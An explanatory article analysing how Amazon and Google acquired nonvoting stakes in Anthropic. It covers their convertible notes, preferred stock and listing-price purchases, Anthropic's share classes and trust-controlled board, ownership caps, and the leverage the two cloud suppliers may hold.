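# Amazon's and Google's minority stakes in Anthropic

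## How Amazon and Google came to own part of Anthropic

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops Claude, a family of models that write text and computer code and carry out tasks for users. Its two largest outside shareholders, Amazon and Google, are cloud companies, which own data centres and rent computing power to other firms, including Anthropic. Training a model like Claude and running it for paying customers takes very large numbers of AI chips, which are processors built for the repetitive arithmetic such models require. Amazon designs AI chips called Trainium, and Google designs chips called TPUs. In the spring of 2026, Amazon announced that Anthropic would use up to five gigawatts of Trainium capacity (the industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw). A statement carried by the Singaporean investor GIC mentions another five gigawatts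 of TPUs from Google and the chip company Broadcom.

The two companies also resell Claude to their own cloud customers for a fee and offer models that compete with it, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, calls this a "frenemy relationship". (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026.)

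Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before the listing, states that the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

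To help keep that balance, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a single special share that pays nothing but carries the right to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board. That majority is four of seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote.

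### Shares, preferred shares and convertible notes

Amazon and Google acquired their stakes in Anthropic over three years, at different prices and through several financial instruments. The differences between these instruments affect how much each company owns.

A share is a slice of ownership that gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and on the proceeds if the company is sold, and usually a vote. Holders of preferred shares are paid before holders of ordinary shares if the company is sold or wound up. Young companies usually sell preferred shares in rounds named by letter, so Anthropic's Series H followed its Series G. Each round also produces a valuation, which is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones.

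A convertible note is a loan that the lender can turn into shares at a price set by its terms. Suppose an investor lends $100 on a note that converts at $10 a share. If the shares later trade at $83, the investor can convert the note into ten shares worth $830. If the company fails before then, the investor is a creditor and has a claim ahead of every shareholder. Until the note converts, the lender owns no shares through it, so a count of shares leaves the note out, as happens with Amazon.

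### The investments in order

Amazon began as a lender, putting $8 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which draws on Amazon's quarterly accounts. It paid in instalments. Game Industry Library's (2025) digest of those accounts lists $1.3 billion for the second quarter of 2025 and a planned $1.4 billion for the fourth. Articles still often give $8 billion as the size of Amazon's investment, but the total is now $18 billion.

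In the second quarter of 2026 Amazon bought $5 billion of Series G and $5 billion of Series H nonvoting preferred stock, bringing its total investment to $18 billion by 30 June. The Series H purchase drew on a $20 billion financing facility, leaving $15 billion available, as EconoTimes also reports. Amazon took no part in the private sale of shares at the listing, so its total was still about $18 billion in November.

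Google started investing in Anthropic in 2023 and had put in over $3 billion by early 2025, with a further $750 million convertible note due that September. Fortune (2026) reported in June that court documents had revealed that Google held roughly 14% of the company. In April 2026 Google pledged up to $40 billion more. It paid $10 billion immediately and made the other $30 billion conditional on Anthropic meeting certain targets.

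Google seems to have paid a second $10 billion before the end of June, though the evidence is indirect. Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, reported that on 30 June it still owed a private company $20 billion in milestone funding, compared with the $30 billion pledged in April. Alphabet does not name the company, but the terms fit Anthropic. Over the same six months, the original cost of Alphabet's private holdings rose from $28.4 billion to $47.6 billion. That $19.2 billion increase fits two payments of $10 billion much better than one, especially since the June total no longer included the rocket company SpaceX, another large Alphabet holding, which listed that month.

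Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H round in May 2026. *Anthropic closes record $65B Series H at a $965B valuation* (2026), a page on an unofficial site, counts $15 billion of that as money cloud companies had pledged earlier, including $5 billion from Amazon. The other $10 billion could be Google's second payment, although Microsoft had also made a pledge. If it was Google's, then Google had invested about $23 billion before the listing, which matches the total Lichtenberg gives.

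Google made its most recent payment when Anthropic listed its shares. A March 2026 agreement allowed Google to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic's stock at the same price as the public. On 20 November, Anthropic closed a private sale of 313 million nonvoting shares to seven companies for about $26 billion, of which Google paid about $10 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner explains that this purchase counted toward the $20 billion of milestone funding in Google's April pledge, leaving $10 billion still to come. Anthropic therefore received money that Google had already promised, but earlier and without conditions.

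| Date | Investor | Instrument | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Google | Several rounds | Over $3 billion |
| Q3 2023 to Q4 2025 | Amazon | Convertible notes | $8 billion |
| April 2026 | Google | First payment of the $40 billion pledge | $10 billion |
| Q2 2026 | Amazon | Series G nonvoting preferred stock | $5 billion |
| Q2 2026 | Amazon | Series H nonvoting preferred stock | $5 billion |
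| By 30 June 2026 | Google | Milestone funding (inferred from Alphabet's accounts) | About $10 billion |
| 20 November 2026 | Google | Nonvoting shares at the listing price | About $10 billion |
| **Total paid** | **Amazon** | | **About $18 billion** |
| **Total paid** | **Google** | | **About $33 billion** |

Most of the conflicting totals come from adding money promised to money paid. Google's early $3 billion plus its $40 billion pledge makes $43 billion, but it has yet to pay $10 billion of that, so it has spent $33 billion. Amazon has paid $18 billion and could still invest another $15 billion, so $33 billion is also Amazon's upper limit. It is unclear whether Google's early $3 billion includes the $750 million note, and the later totals are too rounded to show whether it does.

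### The stakes at the listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). According to Lichtenberg, who takes the share counts from the final prospectus, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares (14.6% of the company) were worth about $161 billion at that price, and Google's 1.77 billion shares (13.4%) about $147 billion. The two companies had paid in about $51 billion, so their combined gain on paper was roughly $260 billion. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, which would put the holdings at about $172 billion and $157 billion.

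EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives slightly different percentages because it used a preliminary filing that assumed a price of $74 and a smaller offering. At the final price of $83, Google's $10 billion bought about 120 million shares instead of 135 million, and Anthropic sold more shares to the public than it had first planned. The final figures of 14.6% and 13.4% are slightly high because they leave out 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale bought under an option. Including those shares lowers each stake by about 0.15 of a percentage point.

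A larger error comes from applying Amazon's 14.6% to the $1.5 trillion valuation that Fortune reported for the listing. This gives $219 billion, far more than Amazon's shares were worth, because the percentages refer to existing shares, which were worth about $1.1 trillion in all. The higher valuation presumably includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for instance to employees and noteholders.

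Amazon is the most important of those noteholders. Some of its notes became shares at the listing, but a contractual cap on its ownership stopped the rest from converting. Full conversion would give Amazon about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of Anthropic, and the additional shares would have been worth about $128 billion at the listing price. Amazon's economic interest in Anthropic is therefore much larger than its 14.6% stake.

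Amazon and Google acquired nearly all of their stakes through their earlier investments. At the valuations of the two rounds, $380 billion for Series G and $965 billion for Series H, the $10 billion Amazon spent on preferred stock would have bought less than 2% of the company. The rest of its holding must have come from the $8 billion it lent between 2023 and 2025. Google's final $10 billion likewise accounts for only about one in fifteen of its shares.

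### The gains already booked

Amazon and Google could report a profit on Anthropic without waiting for the listing. A firm that owns stock in a private company can carry it at cost and revise the value when someone buys similar stock at a different price, a method Alphabet describes in its accounts. Every Anthropic funding round provided such a price. When the valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, existing shareholders could mark up their holdings and count the increase as income, although they had received no cash.

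Amazon (2025) reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other pre-tax income for the second quarter of 2026, primarily from Anthropic. This was nearly double its operating income of $27.5 billion. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* attributes $50.5 billion to a single markup of Amazon's preferred stock in Anthropic. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon booked $62.9 billion of gains on private investments over the first nine months of 2026, most of them on Anthropic.

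Alphabet's gains are bigger, but its accounts do not separate Anthropic from its other holdings. It recorded a gain of $36.9 billion on its equity holdings in the first quarter of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported in April, and $99 billion in the second, which Fortune (2026) attributed mainly to Anthropic and SpaceX together. In the third quarter it had a net loss of $8.66 billion on such holdings, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Lichtenberg mentions an unrealised gain of $117 billion on Alphabet's "private stake", which is probably too much to credit to Anthropic. Alphabet recorded $113.6 billion of net gains on private holdings in the first half of the year, but upward revisions on companies still private on 30 June totalled only $85.7 billion. The difference most likely came from SpaceX, which had gone public by then.

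Fortune criticized these gains, pointing out that the more the cloud companies invest in Anthropic, the more profit they can report, because their own purchases help set the price at which they value their existing shares. The criticism has some merit, but Series H is a weak example. Four investment firms from outside the cloud business led that round, and the cloud companies' earlier pledges made up less than a quarter of the money, so the price did not depend on Amazon and Google alone. Both companies still report better results when Anthropic's price goes up.

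Anthropic recorded losses on the notes as its value rose, because the shares it might have to give noteholders became worth more. Revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026.

### Formal control and leverage

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth $161 billion, but neither its shares nor Google's carry votes except where the law requires them. A stake that large would normally come with a say in how the company is run. Whether the two companies can still influence Anthropic depends on what kind of power is meant.

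Formal control is the legal right to make a decision or to choose those who make it. At Anthropic, the Trust has formal control of four board seats. The seven co-founders control the other three through their company, whose single share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Alphabet's accounts are consistent with this. Alphabet uses a different accounting method for private companies over which it has "significant influence", but not for the large private holding that appears to be Anthropic. This is Alphabet's own judgement, and it has reasons to prefer that answer.

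Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision by offering or withholding something it needs. Amazon and Google can have leverage over Anthropic without votes because they supply it with computing power, funding and a route to customers. Zinner says that suppliers' contracts with Anthropic give them rights that their shares do not, but that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

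A threat gives real leverage only if carrying it out would harm the target more than giving in would, and if whoever makes the threat could bear the consequences of acting on it. Let *H* be the harm Anthropic would suffer if the threat were carried out and *G* be what it would lose by giving in. Anthropic has reason to yield only if *H* is greater than *G*. If it suspects a bluff and puts the probability that the other side will act at *p*, the condition becomes *p* × *H* > *G*. For example, if Anthropic sees a one in four chance that the other side will act, *H* must be more than four times *G*.

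Google has yet to pay $10 billion of milestone funding. Losing that sum might have hurt Anthropic early in 2026, but it would hurt much less after a listing from which Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion. Google could therefore win only a small concession by threatening to withhold the money, and it may have no right to withhold it once Anthropic meets the milestones. Losing a large part of its computing power would be more serious for Anthropic, which could not train or sell its models without it.

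A large stake also makes a dispute more expensive for the investor. If a dispute knocked 10% off Anthropic's share price, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on paper and Google about $15 billion. Each could also lose business from Anthropic, which has promised each of them more than $100 billion in spending. Both could afford the paper loss, since Amazon's operations earn more than $16 billion in a single quarter and Alphabet's earn over twice that. But they may not be willing to take it, and the less willing they seem, the lower Anthropic will put *p*.

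Leverage can also work without a threat. Anthropic's managers know who supplies their chips, and they may drop a plan because they expect a supplier to object. Outsiders would find such a concession very hard to detect, because the supplier would never have had to ask for it.

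## What a nonvoting share lets its holder do

Amazon and Google hold their 28% of Anthropic in Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, these shares have the same rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, except for voting and conversion. If Anthropic paid a dividend of $1 a share, Amazon would receive the same $1 per share as public shareholders, or $1.94 billion in total.

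A Class A share has one vote, while a Class N share has none "except as otherwise required by law". A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder transfers it to an unaffiliated third party. Amazon therefore cannot vote its shares, but most buyers of those shares could.

The co-founders' company, Founder LLC, holds the only Class F share, which has a majority of the general vote and no claim on profits. Two other classes, T and E, carry special votes for the Trust and for employees. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, so business partners are not the only holders of that class.

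| | Class A | Class N | Class F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main holders | The public and the co-founders | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Founder LLC |
| Claim on profits | Yes | Same as Class A | None |
| General vote | One vote per share, 49.9% in total | None | 50.1% |
| Conversion or end | Does not convert | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer | Ends when fewer than three co-founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days |

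### Before the listing

Amazon and Google had no votes in Anthropic when it went public. Fortune reports that in April 2026 Amazon valued its holding at about $74 billion, of which $42.2 billion was convertible notes and $32 billion was nonvoting preferred stock. Court filings that The New York Times obtained in 2025 showed that Google had no votes, no board seat and no right to appoint a board observer, who attends meetings and reads board papers but cannot vote.

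Before the listing, other investors helped elect the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that holders of common shares elected two of the seven directors and holders of voting preferred shares elected one. Since the listing, the holder of the Class F share has decided who fills all three seats.

Anthropic needed its shareholders' approval for this change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Only investors with voting shares gave up power.

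### The general shareholder vote

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. Class F holds 50.1% of this vote regardless of how many other shares exist. Class A holders split the remaining 49.9% in proportion to their shares.

The co-founders also own Class A shares. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts their combined holding at 1.67 billion shares, or 12.6% of the company. Anthropic had about 13.4 billion shares after the listing, including the extra shares the banks bought. At most 9.5 billion of those are Class A shares, after subtracting the Class N shares held by Amazon, Google and the other buyers in the private sale. The co-founders therefore have at least 17% of the Class A votes, which adds about nine percentage points to their 50.1%.

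| Holder | Share of the stock | Share of the general vote |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders, through Class F | None | 50.1% |
| Co-founders, through Class A | 12.6% | About 9% |
| Other Class A holders | Up to 58% | About 41% |
| Amazon | 14.6% | None |
| Google | 13.4% | None |

Voting rights would make little difference to Amazon and Google at present. If all their shares became Class A, they would have 28% of the Class A votes, or 14% of the general vote, and the co-founders could still outvote everyone else. Anthropic warns that public shareholders, too, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, as Lichtenberg notes.

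Amazon's and Google's lack of votes would matter more if the co-founders disagreed. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that when a majority of the co-founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes generally follow the proportions in which Class A holders vote. Suppose 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal and 40% oppose it. The Class F votes then split 60 to 40 as well, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total. Class A holders therefore decide the result, without Amazon and Google. If the two companies held voting shares, they would have 28% of the deciding votes in this case, compared with 14% of the total when the co-founders agree, which is too few to win.

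Class F could last for decades, because four of the seven co-founders can leave without ending it. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but giving away shares does not end Class F either. A founder may also keep voting control of some donated shares. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, votes the shares of two charities.

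Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the co-founders will largely run the company indefinitely. That is a fair reading of the general vote, but the board supervises management, and the Trust still chooses most of the directors. The co-founders' power also depends on their jobs at Anthropic and on the three directors they can elect.

### Rights that do not depend on a general vote

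The phrase "except as otherwise required by law" refers chiefly to section 242 of Delaware's corporation law. Under that section, a charter amendment that would worsen the powers, preferences or special rights of a class of shares needs approval from the holders of a majority of that class, even if those shares normally have no vote. Anthropic would need this approval to give Class N a smaller dividend than Class A or to remove Class N's right to convert on sale.

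Together, Amazon and Google could almost certainly block an amendment of this kind. They hold 3.71 billion Class N shares, while the Public Benefit Fund and the other buyers in the private sale hold about 1.04 billion. Other Class N holders would need another 2.7 billion shares, about a fifth of Anthropic, to outvote the two companies.

This veto is narrow. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against nonvoting shareholders of Snap and Fox who wanted a separate vote on amendments protecting company officers from some lawsuits. The court reasoned that the right to sue belonged to shareholders in general and was not specific to the nonvoting shares. On that reasoning, Class N holders would probably get no separate vote on a change to Anthropic's public purpose, since the change would affect every class alike.

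Class N holders can also sue under section 367 to enforce the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. In a listed company, the plaintiffs must together own 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the listing price, about 24,100 Anthropic shares were worth $2 million. Amazon and Google each easily meet that threshold, but so would many funds and wealthy individuals.

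Winning such a case would be difficult. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and made a choice that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved. If the board delayed a Claude model for safety reasons and Anthropic lost several billion dollars in sales as a result, Amazon could argue that the directors had neglected the shareholders' financial interests, but it would need to show much more than the lost revenue. A board that had considered the risks and costs would have a strong defence.

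Under section 220, a shareholder can also inspect certain company records, such as board minutes and papers given to directors, for a purpose connected with its interest as a shareholder. Amazon and Google are both shareholders, so either could ask for records to investigate suspected misconduct. Helping Gemini or Nova compete with Claude would not be a proper purpose, and a court can restrict how a shareholder uses the records it receives.

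Investors usually negotiate more rights by contract. The US National Venture Capital Association's template *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) lists three common types. Information rights entitle an investor to company accounts and other reports. Registration rights let an investor require the company to register the investor's shares for public sale. Pre-emptive rights let an investor buy part of a later share issue, usually enough to keep its percentage stake.

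Information and pre-emptive rights usually end when a company lists, while registration rights continue for some years. If Anthropic's agreement follows this pattern and Amazon and Google are both parties to it, registration rights are the main part that still matters to them. They could also have separate rights in their own investment contracts, such as the right that let Google buy stock at the listing price.

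### What happens when someone buys or sells

The right to sell is the most valuable right of a Class N holder. If Amazon sold all its shares to unaffiliated investors, its 1.94 billion Class N shares would become Class A shares, and the new owners would have about 17% of the Class A votes, or 8.5% of the general vote. Existing Class A holders would have a smaller share of the vote, but the Class F share would still have 50.1%. Amazon would keep its unconverted notes and its contracts as a supplier and reseller.

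A sale this large would be hard to complete quickly. Amazon has 1.7 times as many shares as were sold in the entire public offering, 1.127 billion. Existing holders normally agree to wait several months after a listing before selling, and selling such a large block could push down the price. Amazon could threaten Anthropic with a sudden sale, but it would lose money on every share it sold below the earlier market price.

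Amazon could instead try to acquire votes by buying Class A shares on the stock market. Class A shares carry one vote each regardless of who owns them, and the description of Class N doesn't prevent its holders from owning both. But $10 billion at the listing price would buy only about 120 million shares, or roughly 0.6% of the general vote. Amazon would also normally have to notify the US merger authorities before making a large purchase of voting shares.

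A standstill agreement, in which an investor promises not to buy more shares or not to seek control for a set period, could forbid such purchases. It is unclear whether Amazon or Google has signed one with Anthropic. Amazon has agreed to a 12% cap, but Lichtenberg describes it as a limit on converting notes into shares, which is different from a ban on buying shares in the market. Any Class A shares Amazon bought might still count toward the cap and reduce the number of notes it could convert.

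In a takeover, Class N holders have even less say. If a rival AI company offered to merge with Anthropic, the board would have to approve the deal before shareholders voted on it, and the Class F share could decide that vote. Amazon and Google would have no vote. Section 242 would probably not help them, because Delaware courts generally do not apply its class vote to changes made through a merger unless the charter extends it to such changes.

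Amazon and Google might have the right to reject the price in a merger. In some mergers, Delaware lets shareholders ask a court to determine the fair value of their shares and receive that sum in cash. Holders of listed shares often lose this right when the buyer pays in its own listed stock. Class N is unlisted and seems to have few holders, so Amazon and Google may keep the right in a deal where Class A holders would not, unless they have waived it by contract. Using the right would affect how much they received but would not stop the merger.

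The rival could also bypass the board and offer to buy shares from their owners. If Amazon and Google both accepted, their shares would generally convert to Class A and give the bidder 14% of the general vote. Even if it held every Class A share, the bidder could not outvote Class F.

Once Class F ended, the same purchase would give the bidder 28% of the general vote, but the bidder would still face a slow contest for the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, reports that the directors will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, an arrangement companies have often used to discourage hostile takeovers. The Trust would also keep its majority of the seats. Amazon and Google could help a bidder by selling it their shares, but that would not give it control of Anthropic.

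### Microsoft's investment in Apple

Lichtenberg compares the arrangement to Microsoft's investment in Apple in 1997. Apple was losing money, and Microsoft bought $150 million of its nonvoting preferred stock. The two companies also settled a patent dispute. Microsoft promised to keep making Office for the Macintosh for five years, and Apple made Microsoft's Internet Explorer the Macintosh's default browser.

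Microsoft's Apple shares were closer to voting shares than Class N is. After three years, Microsoft could convert them into ordinary Apple shares, which carried votes, and keep them. It converted them all in 2000 and 2001. The shares represented roughly 7% of Apple at the time of the deal, and Apple had no equivalent of Class F. Class N shares held by Amazon and Google would gain a general vote only if Amazon or Google sold them, and the buyer would hold that vote.

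The Apple case also shows how a company can have leverage without votes. In the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, the trial judge found in 1999 that Microsoft had threatened to cancel Office for the Macintosh unless Apple made several concessions, including on promoting Internet Explorer. Microsoft made that threat before it owned the preferred stock. Many customers would not buy a computer without Office, so losing it would have hurt Apple more than changing its default browser.

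Microsoft's leverage over Apple in 1997 came from a product that Apple needed, and votes in Apple would have added little to it. Anthropic similarly depends on Amazon and Google for computing power. Two important differences are that Anthropic has more than one large supplier and much more money than Apple had then.

### Why both sides would want shares without votes

Anthropic has a reason to deny votes to companies that sell competing models. A shareholder with 14% of the votes could press for a strategy that helped its own products. Its voting power could also make other suppliers and customers less willing to share plans with Anthropic. Nonvoting shares let Anthropic raise money from both Amazon and Google without giving either company a vote that the other might fear.

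Nonvoting shares also protect the voting power of existing shareholders. When Anthropic sold 313 million Class N shares to business partners at the listing, Class A holders' percentage of the company fell, but their percentage of the vote stayed the same. If Anthropic had sold Class A shares instead, the buyers would have held about 3% of the Class A votes. The difference in votes matters little unless the co-founders disagree or Class F ends.

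Share classes with unequal votes have become common. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Companies often use these classes to keep founders in control after going public. Anthropic's Class F shares keep its founders in control, while its Class N shares separate business partners from other investors.

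Nonvoting shares also make it easier for Amazon and Google to argue that an investment is not a step toward a merger, and let them avoid some US disclosure and trading rules. An investor that acquires more than 5% of a listed class of voting shares must normally report its holding publicly, and one with more than 10% may have to surrender profits from buying and selling within six months. Class N shares do not count toward either threshold.

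The accounting advantage could be larger. An investor with significant influence over a company generally has to report its share of that company's profits and losses. A 14% share of Anthropic's loss in the first half of 2026 would have been about $11 billion before adjustments. Amazon and Alphabet reported gains instead. Having no votes supports the case that an investor lacks significant influence, but auditors also consider board seats and important commercial ties.

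Amazon and Google give up little money by holding nonvoting shares. Investors may pay less for nonvoting shares if they can never gain votes, because a later buyer would face the same restriction. Class N shares largely avoid this problem because they convert to Class A when an unaffiliated investor buys them. Amazon and Google can therefore expect to sell at the Class A price, apart from any discount for the size of the sale.

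## Ownership caps, convertible notes and money paid on milestones

Amazon and Google have no votes in Anthropic, and they also agreed to limits on how much of it they can own. Google's limit is 14.99% and Amazon's is 12%, yet Amazon held 14.6% after the listing. The difference between an ownership cap, a conversion cap and a reporting threshold helps explain how Amazon's stake could be above 12%.

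Suppose a company has 100 shares, and an investor owns ten of them plus a note that converts into ten more. An ownership cap of 12% prevents the investor from owning more than 12% by any route, including buying shares from other holders. A conversion cap of 12% restricts only the note. The investor could convert enough of it to receive two new shares, bringing its stake to 12 of 102 shares (11.8%), and then buy five more on the market. A legal reporting threshold of 5% would require the investor to disclose its holding but would not limit its size.

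*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an issue of a newsletter that compares company filings, points out that Anthropic's prospectus leaves Amazon and Google out of its sections on principal shareholders and related persons. Those sections cover holders of voting securities, and Amazon and Google hold shares without votes. Readers have to piece together the two largest outside stakes from other parts of the document.

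### Google's 15% cap

Court filings revealed in March 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%, the trade publication DatacenterDynamics reported. In *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake*, the technology writer Siegler valued Google's stake at about $8.6 billion.

The cap still stands, and Cape Fear Advisors give it as 14.99%, based on the prospectus Anthropic amended on 10 November 2026. The court filings gave a slightly different number, and it is unclear whether that number was rounded or the two companies rewrote the clause. Limits just under 15% are common in American company contracts, partly because Delaware law restricts mergers between a company and a holder of 15% or more of its voting shares. Google has no voting shares, so that law would not currently affect it.

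Google has invested about $30 billion since those court filings, but its stake has fallen slightly, to 13.4%. Anthropic's valuation rose so quickly that new money bought very little of the company, and Anthropic kept issuing shares to other investors and to employees.

If the cap applies to shares outstanding, Google could receive about 243 million new shares before reaching 14.99%. At the listing price these would cost about $20 billion, twice the $10 billion in milestone funding Google has yet to pay. The cap would interfere with that funding only if Anthropic issued the shares for less than about $41 each, half the listing price.

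Reaching the cap would not necessarily reduce the amount Google could invest in Anthropic. EconoTimes reports that if buying shares at the listing had taken Google over its cap, it would have bought fewer and put the rest of the $10 billion into a note. Google ended up buying all the shares.

### How Amazon holds 14.6% under a 12% cap

As Lichtenberg describes it, Amazon's cap mainly limits conversion of the notes, which can convert only while Amazon's stake stays at or below 12%. The cap also applies to a financing facility that Amazon opened for Anthropic in April 2026. According to Amazon's accounts, as quoted by AllMind, Anthropic can issue common stock for this money after a listing, "subject to our ownership cap".

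A conversion cap would not have stopped Amazon's preferred stock from becoming ordinary shares. That stock became about 1.64 billion Class N shares at the listing, and another 293 million came from the notes, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which uses the final prospectus.

This is only a partial explanation. Without the notes, Amazon's 1.64 billion shares would already have been 12.7% of all shares outstanding. If the cap used that percentage, no notes could have converted, so the contract must count either more shares in the total or fewer shares as Amazon's.

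It is more likely that the cap is measured against a larger total. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 12% of 16.1 billion. Anthropic had 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the listing, or 18.1 billion including every further share it may have to issue under existing plans and contracts. Excluding the shares that Amazon's unconverted notes would become reduces the larger figure to 16.6 billion, of which Amazon has 11.7%. Amazon's stake is therefore close to the cap if the total includes employees' future shares but not the unconverted notes. Differences in timing or in which employee shares count could explain the remaining gap.

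The contract could instead exclude the shares Amazon bought for $10 billion in 2026, but this fits the numbers less well. It would have to exclude about 350 million shares, and the valuations of the two rounds suggest that Amazon received at most about 300 million for that money.

Amazon seems able to waive the cap itself, since both Lichtenberg and Cape Fear Advisors report that it chose not to do so for the listing. A limit that Amazon can remove protects Amazon more than it protects Anthropic or the other shareholders. Notes issued by smaller listed companies often have similar limits, set at 4.99% or 9.99%, so that a conversion does not push the investor over a reporting threshold.

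### What the notes are worth

Before the listing, Amazon held convertible notes with $6.2 billion of principal. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the notes convert into 1.84 billion shares at an average of about $3.37 per share. At the listing price, the notes were worth $152.8 billion, or about $25 for every dollar of principal. By comparison, each dollar Amazon invested in Series H in the spring of 2026 bought shares worth $1.41 at the listing.

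The average combines notes with different terms. Rijo reports that Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in the contracts it filed in October, so outsiders cannot calculate the return on each loan from those contracts.

The $6.2 billion is also less than the $8 billion Amazon originally lent. Amazon presumably converted the other $1.8 billion into preferred stock earlier, since by April 2026 it already held far more preferred stock than it had bought directly. If so, the early loans were even more profitable, as they would account for at least 1.3 billion of Amazon's shares, worth about $60 at the listing price for each dollar lent.

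The value of the notes was uncertain until Anthropic had a market price. On 30 September, Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion, a difference that Cape Fear Advisors could not fully explain. Anthropic records charges as the notes gain value, and these reached $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

These charges will continue because most of the notes are still outstanding. Anthropic issued only 16% of the shares due under them at the listing, although Mowshowitz had written in October that the notes were "already de facto converted". The rest became "rollover notes", which can still convert into 1.55 billion shares. Each $1 rise in Anthropic's share price therefore adds about $1.5 billion to its reported losses, although Anthropic pays out no cash.

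### Why Amazon might keep the cap

Amazon loses little by waiting to convert. The rollover notes convert at the lowest of the existing conversion price, the listing price and a ten-day average of the market price. If Anthropic's shares rose to $100, Amazon would still pay about $3.37 a share. If they fell to $2, it would pay $2 and receive more shares, up to the cap. Until it converts, Amazon also keeps its protection as a creditor.

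The notes also keep some of Anthropic's price swings out of Amazon's profits. Amazon records changes in the notes' value separately, as other comprehensive income. Once the notes become shares, changes in their value would normally count toward Amazon's quarterly profit. If the remaining notes, worth about $128 billion, were converted, a 10% move in Anthropic's share price could raise or lower Amazon's pre-tax profit by almost $13 billion.

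Full conversion would take Amazon's stake past 20%, the level at which American accounting rules presume that a holder of voting stock has significant influence. Amazon's shares carry no voting rights, so the presumption would not apply directly, but auditors would have more reason to examine the relationship.

The rollover notes can convert at the end of any quarter in which Amazon has room under the cap, which can happen when Anthropic issues shares to others. If Amazon is exactly at 12%, it can convert about 14 shares' worth of notes for every 100 new shares issued to others that count toward the total. Converting all the notes this way would require Anthropic to issue more than 11 billion shares to others, nearly as many as it has now.

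Selling shares would make room to convert the notes much faster. Every 100 shares Amazon sold would let it convert notes into about 114 new shares, because conversion also increases the total number of shares. Amazon could convert all its notes by selling about 1.36 billion shares, 70% of what it held at the listing, although it could not sell that many quickly. After the conversion, it would own about 2.1 billion shares.

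Anthropic must repay in cash any notes that have not converted by maturity. At the average conversion price, the rollover notes have about $5.2 billion of principal. If Amazon received only that sum plus interest, it would give up shares worth many times more, so it would almost certainly waive the cap before maturity. The cap is therefore more likely to delay conversion than to prevent it.

### Why the percentages differ

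Reasonable figures for Amazon's stake are 14.6%, 19.2% and 23.6%, depending on which shares are included in the total. The same choice explains the gap between the $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion valuations at the listing.

The 14.6% is Amazon's portion of the 13.22 billion existing (outstanding) shares. The higher valuation uses the fully diluted count, which adds shares the company may have to issue later. Cape Fear Advisors include those listed in the final prospectus and get a total of 18.14 billion shares, worth $1.51 trillion. Amazon's rollover notes account for 1.55 billion of the 4.92 billion additional shares. Most of the rest are for employees, and some are for matching employees' charitable donations or paying the former owners of companies Anthropic has bought.

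The count includes fewer shares than employees have options to buy, to account for the price they must pay. Suppose an employee can buy ten shares at $8.30 each when the market price is $83. The employee would pay $83, enough for the company to buy back one share. The ten options therefore count as nine extra shares.

| Shares in the total | Number | Value at $83 | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
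| Outstanding, without the Public Benefit Fund | 12.37 billion | $1.03 trillion | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| Outstanding | 13.22 billion | $1.10 trillion | 14.6% | 13.4% |
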